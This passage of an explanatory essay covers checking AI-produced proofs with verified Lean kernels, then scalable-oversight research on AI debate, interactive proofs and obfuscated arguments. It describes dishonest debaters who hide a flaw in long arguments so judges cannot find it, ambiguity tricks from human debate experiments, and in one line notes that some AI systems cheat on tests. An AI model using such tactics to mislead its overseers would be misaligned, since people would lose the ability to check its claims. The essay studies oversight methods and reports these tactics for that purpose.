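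Joachim Breitner, who works for the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, responded to the bugs with con-leche, a kernel that comes with a proof of its reliability. As de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, they have a model in set theory, meaning a set of mathematical objects for which they are all true. No objects can make a contradiction true, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of one. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel as well as flaws in Lean's logic.

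The proof is about con-leche's code, but a computer runs a translation of that code, and the program that translates it may have bugs. So Breitner used AI to rewrite con-leche in another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the new version, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. Lean's translator and Rust's are very unlikely to have exactly the same bug. If con-leche and con-ron both accept a proof, a translation bug is therefore unlikely to have made them accept it wrongly.

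Claude wrote con-leche and the proof of its reliability, under Breitner's heavy supervision. Claude also found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Claude's part in all this would be a good reason for suspicion if con-leche had been the only kernel to accept the proof. But nanoda, written by Chris Bailey, and lean4lean, written by Mario Carneiro, accepted it too, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to get past all of these programs, after a summer in which people and AI systems had been searching for bugs that let false proofs through. According to Maier, Sutherland put the chance that "anything is fishy here" at "approximately zero".

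### Is it a proof if nobody can survey it?

Philosophers have argued about such cases since the four-colour theorem was proved. In October 1852 Francis Guthrie, while colouring the counties on a map, wondered whether four colours are always enough to give neighbouring regions different colours. More than a century later, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that they are (Wilson, 2016, *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*). They reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and used a computer to check them.

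The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that mathematicians had not really produced a proof of the four color theorem, because none of them had seen one. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, trace his objection to a requirement that proofs be *surveyable*, meaning that a rational person can grasp and verify the whole. In Tymoczko's view, Appel and Haken had filled a gap in their argument with a computer experiment, so people would know the theorem from experience, like a result in physics, and not by reasoning alone. Secco and Pereira (2017) connect this contrast between proofs and experiments with Wittgenstein's philosophy.

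Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that traditional proofs also rely on experience. When a proof includes a long calculation, readers accept the result partly because they believe that whoever did the calculation made no mistake, which is a belief about a particular event. The owner of the furniture shop is in the same position with her bill, and she may be more likely than a computer to make a mistake. Swart (1980) argued that it is reasonable to count all mathematical truths as knowable by reasoning alone, however people arrive at them, and proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem.

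Tyler Burge gave a different reply in 1998, arguing that a person can know a theorem by reasoning alone even if she learns it from a computer. He held that people are entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents as true unless they have a particular reason for doubt. Her eyes and ears give her access to the message but are not her evidence for it, just as a mathematician's eyesight is not a premise in the proof he reads. This entitlement helps little with a new proof by an AI system, because programs can have bugs and some AI systems cheat on tests, and both are reasons for doubt. The kernels are useful here because people can use them to answer such doubts one at a time.

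The Riemann proof is a purer case than the four-colour theorem was in 1979, because every step is explicit in the published code and the kernels only check it. Appel and Haken's computer carried out part of the argument, using a program written for that purpose. The kernels also check thousands of unrelated theorems, so people have far more experience of how they behave than they had with Appel and Haken's program. The Riemann proof is still not surveyable, so it isn't a proof if Tymoczko's requirement is part of what "proof" means. That does little to help the sceptic, because his premise is about whether people can tell that a conclusion is right, and they can do this whether or not they call their evidence a proof.

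Tanswell and Berg raise a related objection to language models. They accept that people can be very well justified in believing a theorem without properly mathematical justification, for example on the word of an expert. They compare the output of language models to the Miller–Rabin test, which uses randomly chosen numbers to judge whether a large number is prime. A number that is not prime passes each round with a probability of at most 1/4, so its chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a trillion. The test may well be more reliable than a long published proof, but mathematicians do not count passing it as a proof.

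They argue that a language model learns from a finite number of examples, which always fit more than one rule. A model that has added correctly a million times may have learned a rule that gives a different answer from addition for some number it has not yet encountered. They doubt that Lean removes this problem, because a model translating a prose proof into Lean could misinterpret a concept, and the kernel would then check something other than the proof people had in mind.

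This is a fair warning about prose papers that come with Lean code, but it applies much less to the Riemann proof, where the Lean code is the published proof and people had settled the statement beforehand. If Claude had used a concept in a deviant way halfway through, either the kernel would have rejected the proof because a step failed, or the steps would still lead to the Riemann hypothesis. Tanswell and Berg could still point out that no expert can become convinced by considering each step, which is another condition philosophers have placed on proofs. But they allow that people can be well justified in other ways, which is enough to refute the sceptic's premise.

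Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, worry instead about the checkers. If people trust a proof because a program accepted it, they have to trust that program and the compiler, operating system and chip it depends on. Each is too complicated for anyone to inspect completely, and each kind has failed before. In 1994, for instance, people discovered that Intel's Pentium chip got some divisions wrong. Yu and Jia ask how anyone can escape this "recursive dependency on unverifiable verifiers".

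Checking the checkers never completely removes the need for trust. Even con-leche's proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. But this matters most when each checker is as hard to trust as the thing it checks. Here people have to trust a few much smaller programs, which they have tested on other proofs, instead of 17 million new lines. They can also run those programs on different machines. To hide an error in the proof, a faulty chip would have to make several different programs fail at exactly that error while their other results still looked normal. Ordinary mathematicians also depend on their memories, their colleagues and the consistency of set theory.

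Size may become a more practical problem than the regress. De Moura reports that one Lean project already has more than 50 million lines and that people have proposed libraries of over a billion lines, which the outside kernels cannot yet handle. Machines might then produce formal proofs faster than other machines can check them, at least for anyone without a very large computer.

A kernel also helps only when people can state the conclusion exactly and already accept the premises. A proof assistant could check for the owner of Wiener's bottle factory that a production plan earns the most profit if customers buy a million bottles next year, but not whether they will buy that many. Arguments about medicine, policy or reactor safety contain many premises like this one, and a person who cannot follow the arguments needs some other way to find the weak step.

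## Debate between machines before a human judge

Where a proof assistant cannot help, a second machine that reads as fast as the first one writes could check the whole argument and point to a suspected flaw. A person would then have to judge only that point. In Fredkin's story, Sam and George talk too fast for the visitor to take part. If they disagreed and each tried to convince him, their speed would help him, because they could do nearly all the reading for him.

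### Questioning a stronger machine

Computer scientists first studied a simpler case, in which a powerful machine, the prover, tries to convince a weaker one, the verifier, that a statement is true. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) introduced *interactive proofs*, in which the verifier "must actively ask questions" instead of just reading a proof.

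Suppose a colour-blind customer of the furniture shop wants two cushions of different colours, but the two the owner offers look the same to him. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to her again and asks whether he did. If the colours differ, she can always tell. If the cushions are identical, she has to guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or less than one in a million. So if she answers correctly 20 times in a row, he can be practically certain that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference.

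An interactive proof must have two properties. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. *Soundness* means that no prover, however powerful, can convince the verifier of a false statement, except with a small probability. By the early 1990s, computer scientists had shown that a single untrusted prover can convince a fast verifier of the answers to a very wide range of problems.

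Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that interactive proofs need an exact mathematical definition of the problem. People can judge whether a clause in a contract is fair, but nobody can write out the rule they apply. Researchers therefore treat the person as a black box that answers questions without revealing how it reaches the answers. The most powerful theorems about interactive proofs are false for problems that depend on a black box. One way round this is to add a second prover that competes with the first.

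### The rules of a debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through *debate*, in which two systems argue against each other and a weaker judge decides who is right. Each system states its answer to a question, and the two then take turns making short statements. One system's win is the other's loss. Neither has to lie, because each chooses its own answer, and they may choose the same one.

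"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two systems debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or the weather. All the possible points and replies form a huge tree, and the debate follows a single branch, which the debaters choose because they think it decides the matter. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go who can't tell a good move from a bad one can still see which of two experts has won.

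The proposal depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that experiments are needed to find out whether this is true in a given setting.

### A million receipts

Suppose a ministry needs to know how much of its staff's spending last year was allowed under its rules. It has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) receipts, and it takes judgement to decide whether an expense such as a dinner with a supplier was proper. An official who spent one minute on each receipt would need almost nine working years. Alice goes through them all and reports that the proper expenses come to $61,400,000, but Bob says this total is wrong.

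The official asks Alice for the total for the first 524,288 receipts. She answers $30,900,000, which commits her to $30,500,000 for the rest. If her overall total is wrong, at least one of these two figures must be wrong. Bob says which half he rejects, and Alice splits it again. The number of receipts in dispute falls to 262,144 after the second round, 1,024 after the tenth and one after the twentieth. The remaining receipt is for a $240 dinner. Alice counted the whole amount, and Bob says none of it was a proper expense. The official reads the rule and the receipt and decides between them.

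If Alice is honest and all her figures are right, then whichever half Bob rejects each time, he will end up at a receipt that she judged correctly. The procedure also works for an argument in which each step depends on the one before. Alice states what it has established halfway through, and Bob either rejects this or accepts it and rejects the second half.

Doubling the length of an argument adds only one round to the debate. An argument of 17 million lines would take 25 rounds.

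### What the judge and the honest debater must get right

The official has to be right about the particular receipt she examines, not just about most receipts, because a dishonest debater can influence which one she sees. If she misjudges one receipt in a thousand, there are about a thousand in the pile that she would get wrong. Even if Alice's total is correct, Bob can win if he knows the official's weaknesses and steers the debate to one of those receipts.

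A judge can rule on a step in an argument without understanding every word of it. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. One debater, Alice, says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and the debaters continue until they disagree about one small inference. The judge may not know what a "left adjoint" is, but if both debaters accept that a certain object is the left adjoint of something unique, and that left adjoints are unique, she can conclude that the object is unique. Alice cannot then claim a different mistake, because she committed to this one being the first. Irving and colleagues expect the example to make readers uneasy, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but has a hidden flaw.

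The honest debater also has to know which half is wrong. Suppose Alice misjudged exactly one receipt, and Bob has to pick the half that contains it 20 times in a row. If he picks correctly 99% of the time, he reaches that receipt in about 82% of debates. At 90%, he reaches it in only 12%, and if he guesses at random, his chance is less than one in a million. Bob can avoid guessing by judging every receipt himself. But some arguments are so long and complicated that even an honest debater who knows the conclusion is false cannot find the error.

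### The theorem about PSPACE

Irving and colleagues proved that debate could in principle settle much harder questions than the judge could answer alone. For any problem in the class PSPACE, a judge working in polynomial time can reach the right answer if both debaters argue optimally.

A judge works in *polynomial time* if the number of steps she needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If the question has 100 symbols and the power is three, she needs about a million steps, which a computer can do almost instantly. If the number of steps instead grew exponentially, doubling with each symbol, she would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is more than 10³⁰.

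*PSPACE* contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A computer can reuse its memory, so a small memory can support a very long calculation. For example, a counter with 100 binary digits can step through 2¹⁰⁰ values. Repeated halving reduces a calculation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps to a single step in 100 rounds, but in each round Alice has to write down everything in the computer's memory at the midpoint. The judge can read this only if the memory is small.

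*Optimal play* means that a debater who can force a win always does so, whatever the opponent says. The proof uses the fact that every problem in PSPACE is equivalent to asking whether Alice can force a win in a game where she moves first, she and Bob take turns, and a simple algorithm determines the winner. In a debate, the moves are statements and the algorithm is the judge. If both play optimally, Alice wins exactly when the answer to the original problem is yes.

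The judge can handle harder problems when the debaters make more statements. If they make none, she has to solve the problem herself. If Alice makes one, the judge can check a solution she could not have found herself, such as a completed sudoku. If Bob then replies, she can also judge a claim that a solution is the best available, because Bob will name a better one if there is one.

The judge in the theorem is an algorithm, not a person, and Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only". They also accept that no practical system will play optimally. To state the midpoint of a calculation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps, Alice has to know it, and unless there is a shortcut, a computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to finish the calculation. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters who come close to optimal play will still be honest, but they admit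 that this is far from a solid argument. Training could also cycle instead of settling on honesty. Two honest debaters might forget how to expose lies because they never meet any, and then one of them could start to lie and win.

### Less work for the honest side

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed *doubly-efficient debate* to avoid impossible amounts of computing. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument. In the simplest version, Alice writes out the whole argument, Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step. For an argument with T steps, the honest debater's work is roughly proportional to T log T, or about 21 million operations for the receipts.

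This version can settle only questions that people could settle themselves if they had time to read the whole argument. It would work for the million receipts but not for a calculation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind tasks like drafting laws or contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and it is impractical for experts to read every draft closely. With doubly-efficient debate, a person would need to read only a few sentences of each draft.

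People may disagree even about a single step. Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because she considers it flawed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would have her predict the share of human raters who would agree, such as three quarters. If Bob objects, raters look at that study, and Alice wins if the actual share is close enough to her prediction.

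This can take a huge number of ratings, because small errors in Alice's predictions may add up over a long argument. The number depends on K, which measures how much the conclusion can shift when individual judgements shift slightly. With K = 1, the published formula gives 192 × 150² × ln 100, or about 20 million ratings of one disputed step, whether there are a thousand steps or a trillion. It would be cheaper for the ministry to have people read every receipt, though a better analysis could probably reduce the number of ratings.

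*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method in which Bob doesn't need to know where Alice's mistake is, as long as her argument would still hold with a few mistakes in it. In an example like the paper's, a claim counts as true if most of 60 published studies support it, and Alice says that 40 do. If the claim is false, at most 30 do, so Alice must be wrong about at least 10 of her 40. Bob picks one of the 40 at random for closer examination, and has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching a mistake. If he does this ten times, his chance of catching one is at least 94%.

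If Alice said that 31 studies support the claim, she might be wrong about only one, and Bob would have to examine all 31 to find the error. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob win if he shows that her argument is this fragile. They consider this rule reasonable when every step relies on fuzzy human judgement.

The method needs many more repetitions when arguments rest on other arguments. If Bob has a 1 in 4 chance at each of five levels, he catches Alice in only about one debate in a thousand, so the debaters have to repeat the debate thousands of times. Li and colleagues proved that no method can do fundamentally better for such arguments if it treats human judgement as a black box. Their method also cannot help with Alice's exact total for the ministry, because a single misjudged receipt makes the total wrong. It could help if the ministry only wanted to know whether most of the receipts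 were for proper expenses, and Alice said that two thirds were.

### Debaters who have to learn

The PSPACE theorem assumes that the debaters already know how to win. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that a winning strategy can exist without any machine being able to find it. They also think that classes like PSPACE measure the wrong kind of advantage, because these classes depend on the hardest cases of a problem, which are probably too hard for any computer people could build. They expect AI systems to surpass people mainly by learning facts about the world that people have not learned. For example, they think AlphaFold can predict the shapes of proteins because it has learned what natural proteins are like, not because it can solve every case of a very hard problem.

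They therefore count the wrong answers that debaters give while learning what convinces the judge. Alice answers a series of questions, and after each debate she hears the judge's verdict but never the right answer. Suppose each debater tries to minimise the number of debates it could lose in the worst case. In Bob's worst case, Alice is right every time and he loses every debate whatever he says, so even always giving in counts as optimal for him. In one example, Alice then gets at least a quarter of her answers wrong on average, although she can expect to lose fewer than two debates. The problem disappears if Bob's score includes only the debates he could have won.

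In another example, debaters with this better scoring can still get half of their answers wrong, while two that cooperate to learn the truth make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues built these examples to make a point, so the examples prove that opposition can be worse than cooperation, but not that it usually is. However, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also found an advantage for cooperation when the judge was weak.

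Their result about mistaken judges is more worrying. Suppose cooperating debaters with a perfect judge would make at most d mistakes before they had learned enough. Lechner and colleagues show that k wrong verdicts can lead to a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. In ordinary learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each guess, the harm from k wrong labels can be limited to about k extra mistakes, plus a number that grows more slowly. The official who misjudges one receipt in a thousand could therefore do more damage as a trainer than you would expect from her error rate.

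### A person questioning one machine

Many people who use AI have only one machine to question and no opponent to challenge it. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when such a person can rely on the machine's answer without seeing how it works inside. They do not count a language model's explanation as evidence, because it may not describe how the model reached its answer. They count only checks that a false claim has a known chance of failing, whatever the model says. Unlike the classical theory of interactive proofs, their account allows for people who make mistakes when they carry out a check.

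One example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no clashes. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that Lee's talk must not overlap with Lee's panel, then draws requirements at random and checks each against the records. If there are J requirements and the schedule has a clash, each draw has at least a 1/J chance of picking a requirement that the schedule violates. If she also makes the comparison correctly with a probability of at least c, a bad schedule passes each check with a probability of at most 1 − c/J. She rejects the schedule as soon as a check fails. She accepts it only after enough passes that a bad schedule would have had, for example, less than a 5% chance of getting that far, whatever strategy the model used.

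But with 100 requirements and c = 0.9, she needs 332 passes in a row, so it would be quicker to check all 100 requirements once. The extra checks also make it easier to reject a good schedule by mistake, because a single slip may be enough. The theorem guarantees only that she will accept a good schedule with a probability of at least 0.9³³², which is practically zero. An opponent who had read the whole schedule could point to the clash, leaving her only one comparison to make.

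Random checks do much better when each has a good chance of exposing a mistake. Suppose a model has multiplied two large tables of numbers (matrices). Freivalds' check tests the result with randomly chosen numbers. It takes far less work than redoing the multiplication and catches a wrong result at least half of the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five of these checks with one full multiplication that takes the same total effort. They want a person to accept a wrong result at most 5% of the time and a right one at least 90% of the time. Five checks meet both targets, with figures of at most 3.3% and at least 91.1%. With the full multiplication, the person might accept a wrong result 6.2% of the time.

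These figures depend on guesses about how often people make mistakes. If the full multiplication is half as mentally demanding as Zhang and colleagues assumed, it also meets both targets.

No people took part in the experiments, and the model that played the verifier followed no fixed rules about what to check. On one set of difficult science questions, 93.5% of the answers it accepted without revision were right, compared with 51.1% of the rest. On a harder set, the same pair of models did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The verifier accepted 32% of the wrong first answers and 25% of the right ones.

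### Reading 23 digits

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little a judge might need to read. One debater, Alice, carries out a calculation made of simple logical operations and writes down the result of each. The other, Bob, names an operation he thinks she got wrong. If there are 2²⁰ operations, he needs 20 binary digits to name one. The judge reads these and three more, for the operation's two inputs and the output Alice gave, so she reads 23 binary digits of an argument that contains more than a million.

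The judge could not settle a million-digit question by reading many fewer than 20 digits. If the answer depends on every digit, then for each digit there must be some possible debate in which she reads it. Each digit she reads can send her to one of two places next, so 20 digits are just enough to give her a million places to look. This calculation assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes.

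The people who use a system trained by debate may read even less of the debate than the judge. In the plan of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, people judge debates only during training. Afterwards the machines debate without a human judge, and users trust one machine's answer as long as its opponent does not object. But the opponent may be silent because the argument is sound or because it missed a mistake, and a user who hasn't read the argument cannot tell which.

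The less often Bob misses Alice's mistakes, the more the judge can rely on his silence. Suppose that half of Alice's answers are wrong, and that Bob never objects to a right one. If he catches 95% of the wrong answers, an answer he does not challenge is right about 95% of the time. A judge with so much to lose that she needs to be more than 90% sure can act on that answer. If Bob catches only 60%, the figure falls to 71%, and she should not act.

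## Arguments whose error cannot be found

Repeated halving exposes Alice's mistake only if Bob knows which half to reject. He may be certain that her conclusion is false, because he has worked out the right answer another way, without knowing which of her steps is wrong. An *obfuscated argument* is a long wrong argument whose flaw neither the judge nor the opposing debater can locate. Such arguments are the main theoretical objection to debate. If they are common, a second machine may not much help a judge who cannot follow the first.

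### The physics debates

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe running into this problem when they tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. The debaters argued about physics problems, including ones about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Judges had to pass a short test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so they could follow an argument but probably could not solve the problems alone.

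At first, dishonest debaters used simpler tricks. They avoided precise answers, or made an ambiguous statement early on and later claimed whichever meaning suited them. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop these tricks. For example, a debater could question one of the opponent's teammates, who had seen the debate only up to the ambiguous statement. If the teammate's answer contradicted what the opponent said later, the judge would see the contradiction.

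The researchers found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build one for every physics problem they were studying. In their examples, nobody could tell at the early branching points which half of the argument contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easier way to find it than to examine every claim.

Building such an argument takes little knowledge. Suppose Alice is debating Bob and has to defend the false claim that a bridge is safe, and neither of them knows whether its bolts are sound. She says that the bolts are sound, and that if they are sound, the bridge is safe. The first claim is false if the bolts are faulty, and the second is false if they are sound. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false, so exactly one of her claims is false in either case. Bob may know from a load test that the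 bridge is unsafe, but the test doesn't tell him which claim to attack.

Alice can then defend each claim with two more. Barnes and Christiano give a formula for choosing the two so that a true claim splits into two true ones, and a false claim splits into one true and one false. After 20 rounds, Alice's argument consists of 1,048,576 claims, exactly one of which is false.

### What the judge sees

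Bob can tell the judge that the argument must contain a mistake, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, one debater who defends it, and another who says it contains a mistake but can't find it. Every step she checks in the correct argument will be right, and so will nearly every step she checks in the wrong one.

If an argument has one flaw in a million steps and the judge examines 100 steps at random, she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. If she began by thinking there was a 50% chance that the argument was wrong, she should still put that chance at 49.9975% after seeing 100 good steps. To have an even chance of finding the flaw, she would have to examine half a million steps.

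If Alice had written out all million steps, a machine could examine them, which is how the honest debater wins in the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. But some arguments are too long even for a machine to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument can be short in a form an AI could judge but too long to write out in a form a person could judge. A machine might use concepts that a person would have to replace with an enormous number of simpler steps. The debaters can then write out only a few branches, and Bob has to choose them without having seen the rest.

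Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that it is not prime, but factoring such numbers is so hard that a widely used cipher relies on that difficulty. Suppose Alice says that the number is prime. She picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one of these ranges, but if he could reliably say which one each time she split a range, he could find a factor. To write out her argument in full, Alice would have to rule out more than 10³⁰⁸ possible factors one by one.

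Barnes and Christiano do not expect this particular example to defeat debate. Bob could explain to the judge that a mistake in the proof behind a primality test is much easier to find than a factor of a huge number. Alice's failure to find a mistake would then be evidence for his proof, but his failure to find a factor would not be evidence for her claim. They saw no such clear difference in the physics debates. Even experts can take a long time to find a mistake in a proof they can read. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

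The judge could refuse to accept any long argument that a single mistake would ruin, but she would then reject many honest arguments too. Barnes and Christiano mapped out parts of two honest physics arguments and had about 30 claims in each before they were halfway through. To side with the honest debater on a final claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

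Honest debaters need such long arguments because experts often know more than they can demonstrate. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may be justifiably 90% sure of an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. She may also distrust Alice's approach because it makes the problem messy, but she would find it hard to prove to a judge that the messiness is a bad sign.

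### Reading a few random digits

Random checks work much better for formally stated proofs. In the 1990s Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and other computer scientists proved the *PCP theorem* (short for "probabilistically checkable proofs"). It shows that anyone with a formal proof can rewrite it so that a checker needs to read only a small, fixed number of randomly chosen binary digits, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes. If the statement has no proof, anything Alice writes down will fail at least half the time. The chance that it passes 20 independent checks is at most 1 in 2²⁰, less than one in a million.

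The rewriting works by spreading a mistake over the whole text. For example, the strings 101 and 100 differ only in the last digit. Each can be rewritten as a string with one digit for each of the eight ways to choose some, all or none of its three positions. The new digit is 1 if the digits in the chosen positions add up to an odd number and 0 if they add up to an even one. The two new strings differ in four of their eight places, because half of the choices include the last position. Two million-digit strings that differ in one digit would also become strings that differ in half their places. Those strings would be impossibly long, so practical versions use shorter codes, and they need further checks that the encoded text is a proof.

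The Riemann proof does not need any of this, because a kernel can check all 17 million lines in minutes. The PCP theorem would be much more useful for arguments about medicine or policy, which have no kernel, but it requires someone to write the rules for a valid step as equations, and nobody can do that for human judgement. To check the ministry's receipts this way, the official might have to judge three times the first receipt plus five times the second. The official would have no idea how to judge that combination, although an equation would give it a value.

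A better encoding won't solve this in general. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method with a single prover works for every calculation that uses a black box. If the black box's answers are unpredictable and the result depends on all of them, the verifier has to check every answer. Adding up the ministry's exact total is a calculation of this kind.

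Chen and colleagues show that random checks do work when some mistakes would not change the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion would change only if more than 1% of the human judgements behind it changed. If that conclusion is wrong, more than 1% of the judgements must be wrong, so a person who checks 300 at random has at least a 95% chance of finding a mistake. The machine must commit to the whole list before it learns which judgements the person will check, and must prove separately that the conclusion follows from the list. It can do both with standard methods from cryptography. This method needs no second debater, which Chen and colleagues consider an advantage because debate works only if the two machines are about equally able and one of them is truthful.

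### Probabilities instead of accusations

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps the second debater but no longer requires him to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each one. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. In the last round a person judges the claim that remains. Alice gains if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction. The larger his error, the more she gains or loses. In each round, the scoring also compares Bob's new probabilities with his earlier ones and penalizes him if they contradict each other.

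Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says the conclusion is false but each subclaim has a 99% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says 99% is too low. In 99 cases out of 100 the subclaim is true and she gains 0.01, but in the other case it is false and she loses 0.99. On average she gains nothing, and she would do no better by saying 99% was too high. So Bob keeps her from profiting from a false argument even though he can't find the mistake.

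Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare an obfuscated argument to a program written as one giant function. A reviewer may be fairly sure that the program contains bugs but unable to point to one. Under the paper's debate protocol, the reviewer can give the program a low probability of working, and the programmer must then supply convincing tests.

The main theorem is that for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who can keep her from gaining much by lying, without needing too much more computing power than she does. This holds only if Alice splits each claim into a few parts at a time. The bound on Bob's work contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and more than a billion billion for twenty. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, also lists an open problem of how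 to bring back counterarguments, which this protocol gives up.

The proof constructs the right Bob with a procedure that nobody can run, because each step requires the true answers. Training would have to produce him, or something close to him. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried this with small language models on questions about long passages, using stronger models in place of the human judge. For the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy did not clearly improve from around 60%, and the prover often produced subclaims that had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou do not think this refutes the theory. They conclude that training does not reliably lead models to the behaviour that the protocol rewards, and they consider this a structural problem, not just a result of using small models. But their models were small, their debates were short,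 and they did not test arguments with hidden flaws, so their results are better evidence of how hard it is to train models for the protocol than of whether it exposes such arguments.

### The stability condition

An honest Alice can also lose a prover-estimator debate. Suppose all 100 of her subclaims are true, but a dishonest Bob again says that the conclusion is false and that each subclaim has a 99% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only one percentage point on each subclaim, so Alice can gain only 0.01 by challenging one. If each subclaim depends on another 100, Bob can reduce his error on each of those to one part in 10,000, and with a third level, to one part in a million.

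To rule this out, the protocol requires Alice's argument to be *stable*, which means that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities can cause only a small error in the conclusion's. If none of the subclaims' probabilities is off by more than ε, the conclusion's probability can be off by at most ρ times ε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is.

The earlier argument from 60 published studies meets the condition with ρ = 4, because at least 10 of the 40 studies that Alice counts as support would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. Bob can therefore deny the conclusion outright only if he is off by at least 25% on some of those studies, and Alice can then challenge him on one of them. An argument with 100 steps that all have to be right has ρ = 100, so it is far too fragile to be practical, and a long mathematical proof is even more fragile.

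The number of debates needed before training gives a useful signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, this is 64 when ρ is 4 but a million when ρ is 100. If each claim splits into 100 subclaims, three levels also produce a million final claims, so with ρ at 100 the debates would save nothing over examining every one.

The guarantee against dishonest provers does not depend on this condition. If an argument is not stable, Alice may fail to win with a true conclusion, but she still cannot expect to gain from arguing for a false one. That is the better kind of failure for someone who has to decide whether a reactor is safe, although it means that some true conclusions will not be accepted.

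An earlier preprint of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* defined stability differently, which made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version lists them as authors.

### Letting Bob object to fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by the same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen, describes a protocol in which Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too fragile or pick a subclaim at random. He does not have to estimate any probabilities, but he does have to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims.

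Bob picks some subclaims more often than others. Suppose all 60 studies used the same kind of measuring instrument, and the conclusion also requires the instrument to be accurate. Alice's conclusion can then be wrong because the instrument is inaccurate or because at least 10 of her 40 supporting studies are wrong. Bob gives the instrument a weight of 1 and each of the 40 studies a weight of 0.1, so any set of mistakes that overturns the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. All the weights add up to 5, so if he picks in proportion to weight, he has at least a 1 in 5 chance of picking a mistake. If he picked all 41 subclaims equally often, he would examine a faulty instrument in only 1 of every 41 debates.

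The smallest total weight that works is the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*. This equals ρ, so the new protocol handles the same arguments as prover-estimator debate, but with stronger guarantees. The new protocol gives Bob a known minimum chance of catching Alice on every question she answers wrongly. The older guarantee holds only on average, so Alice could meet it while deceiving the judge about one rare but important question. Under the new protocol, honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, which makes training harder.

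Even when Bob needs thousands of debates, they can take far less work than checking the whole argument. If each claim depends on 60 subclaims and there are five levels, the full argument ends in almost 778 million claims, but with ρ = 4 Bob has a 95% chance of catching a false conclusion after about 3,070 debates.

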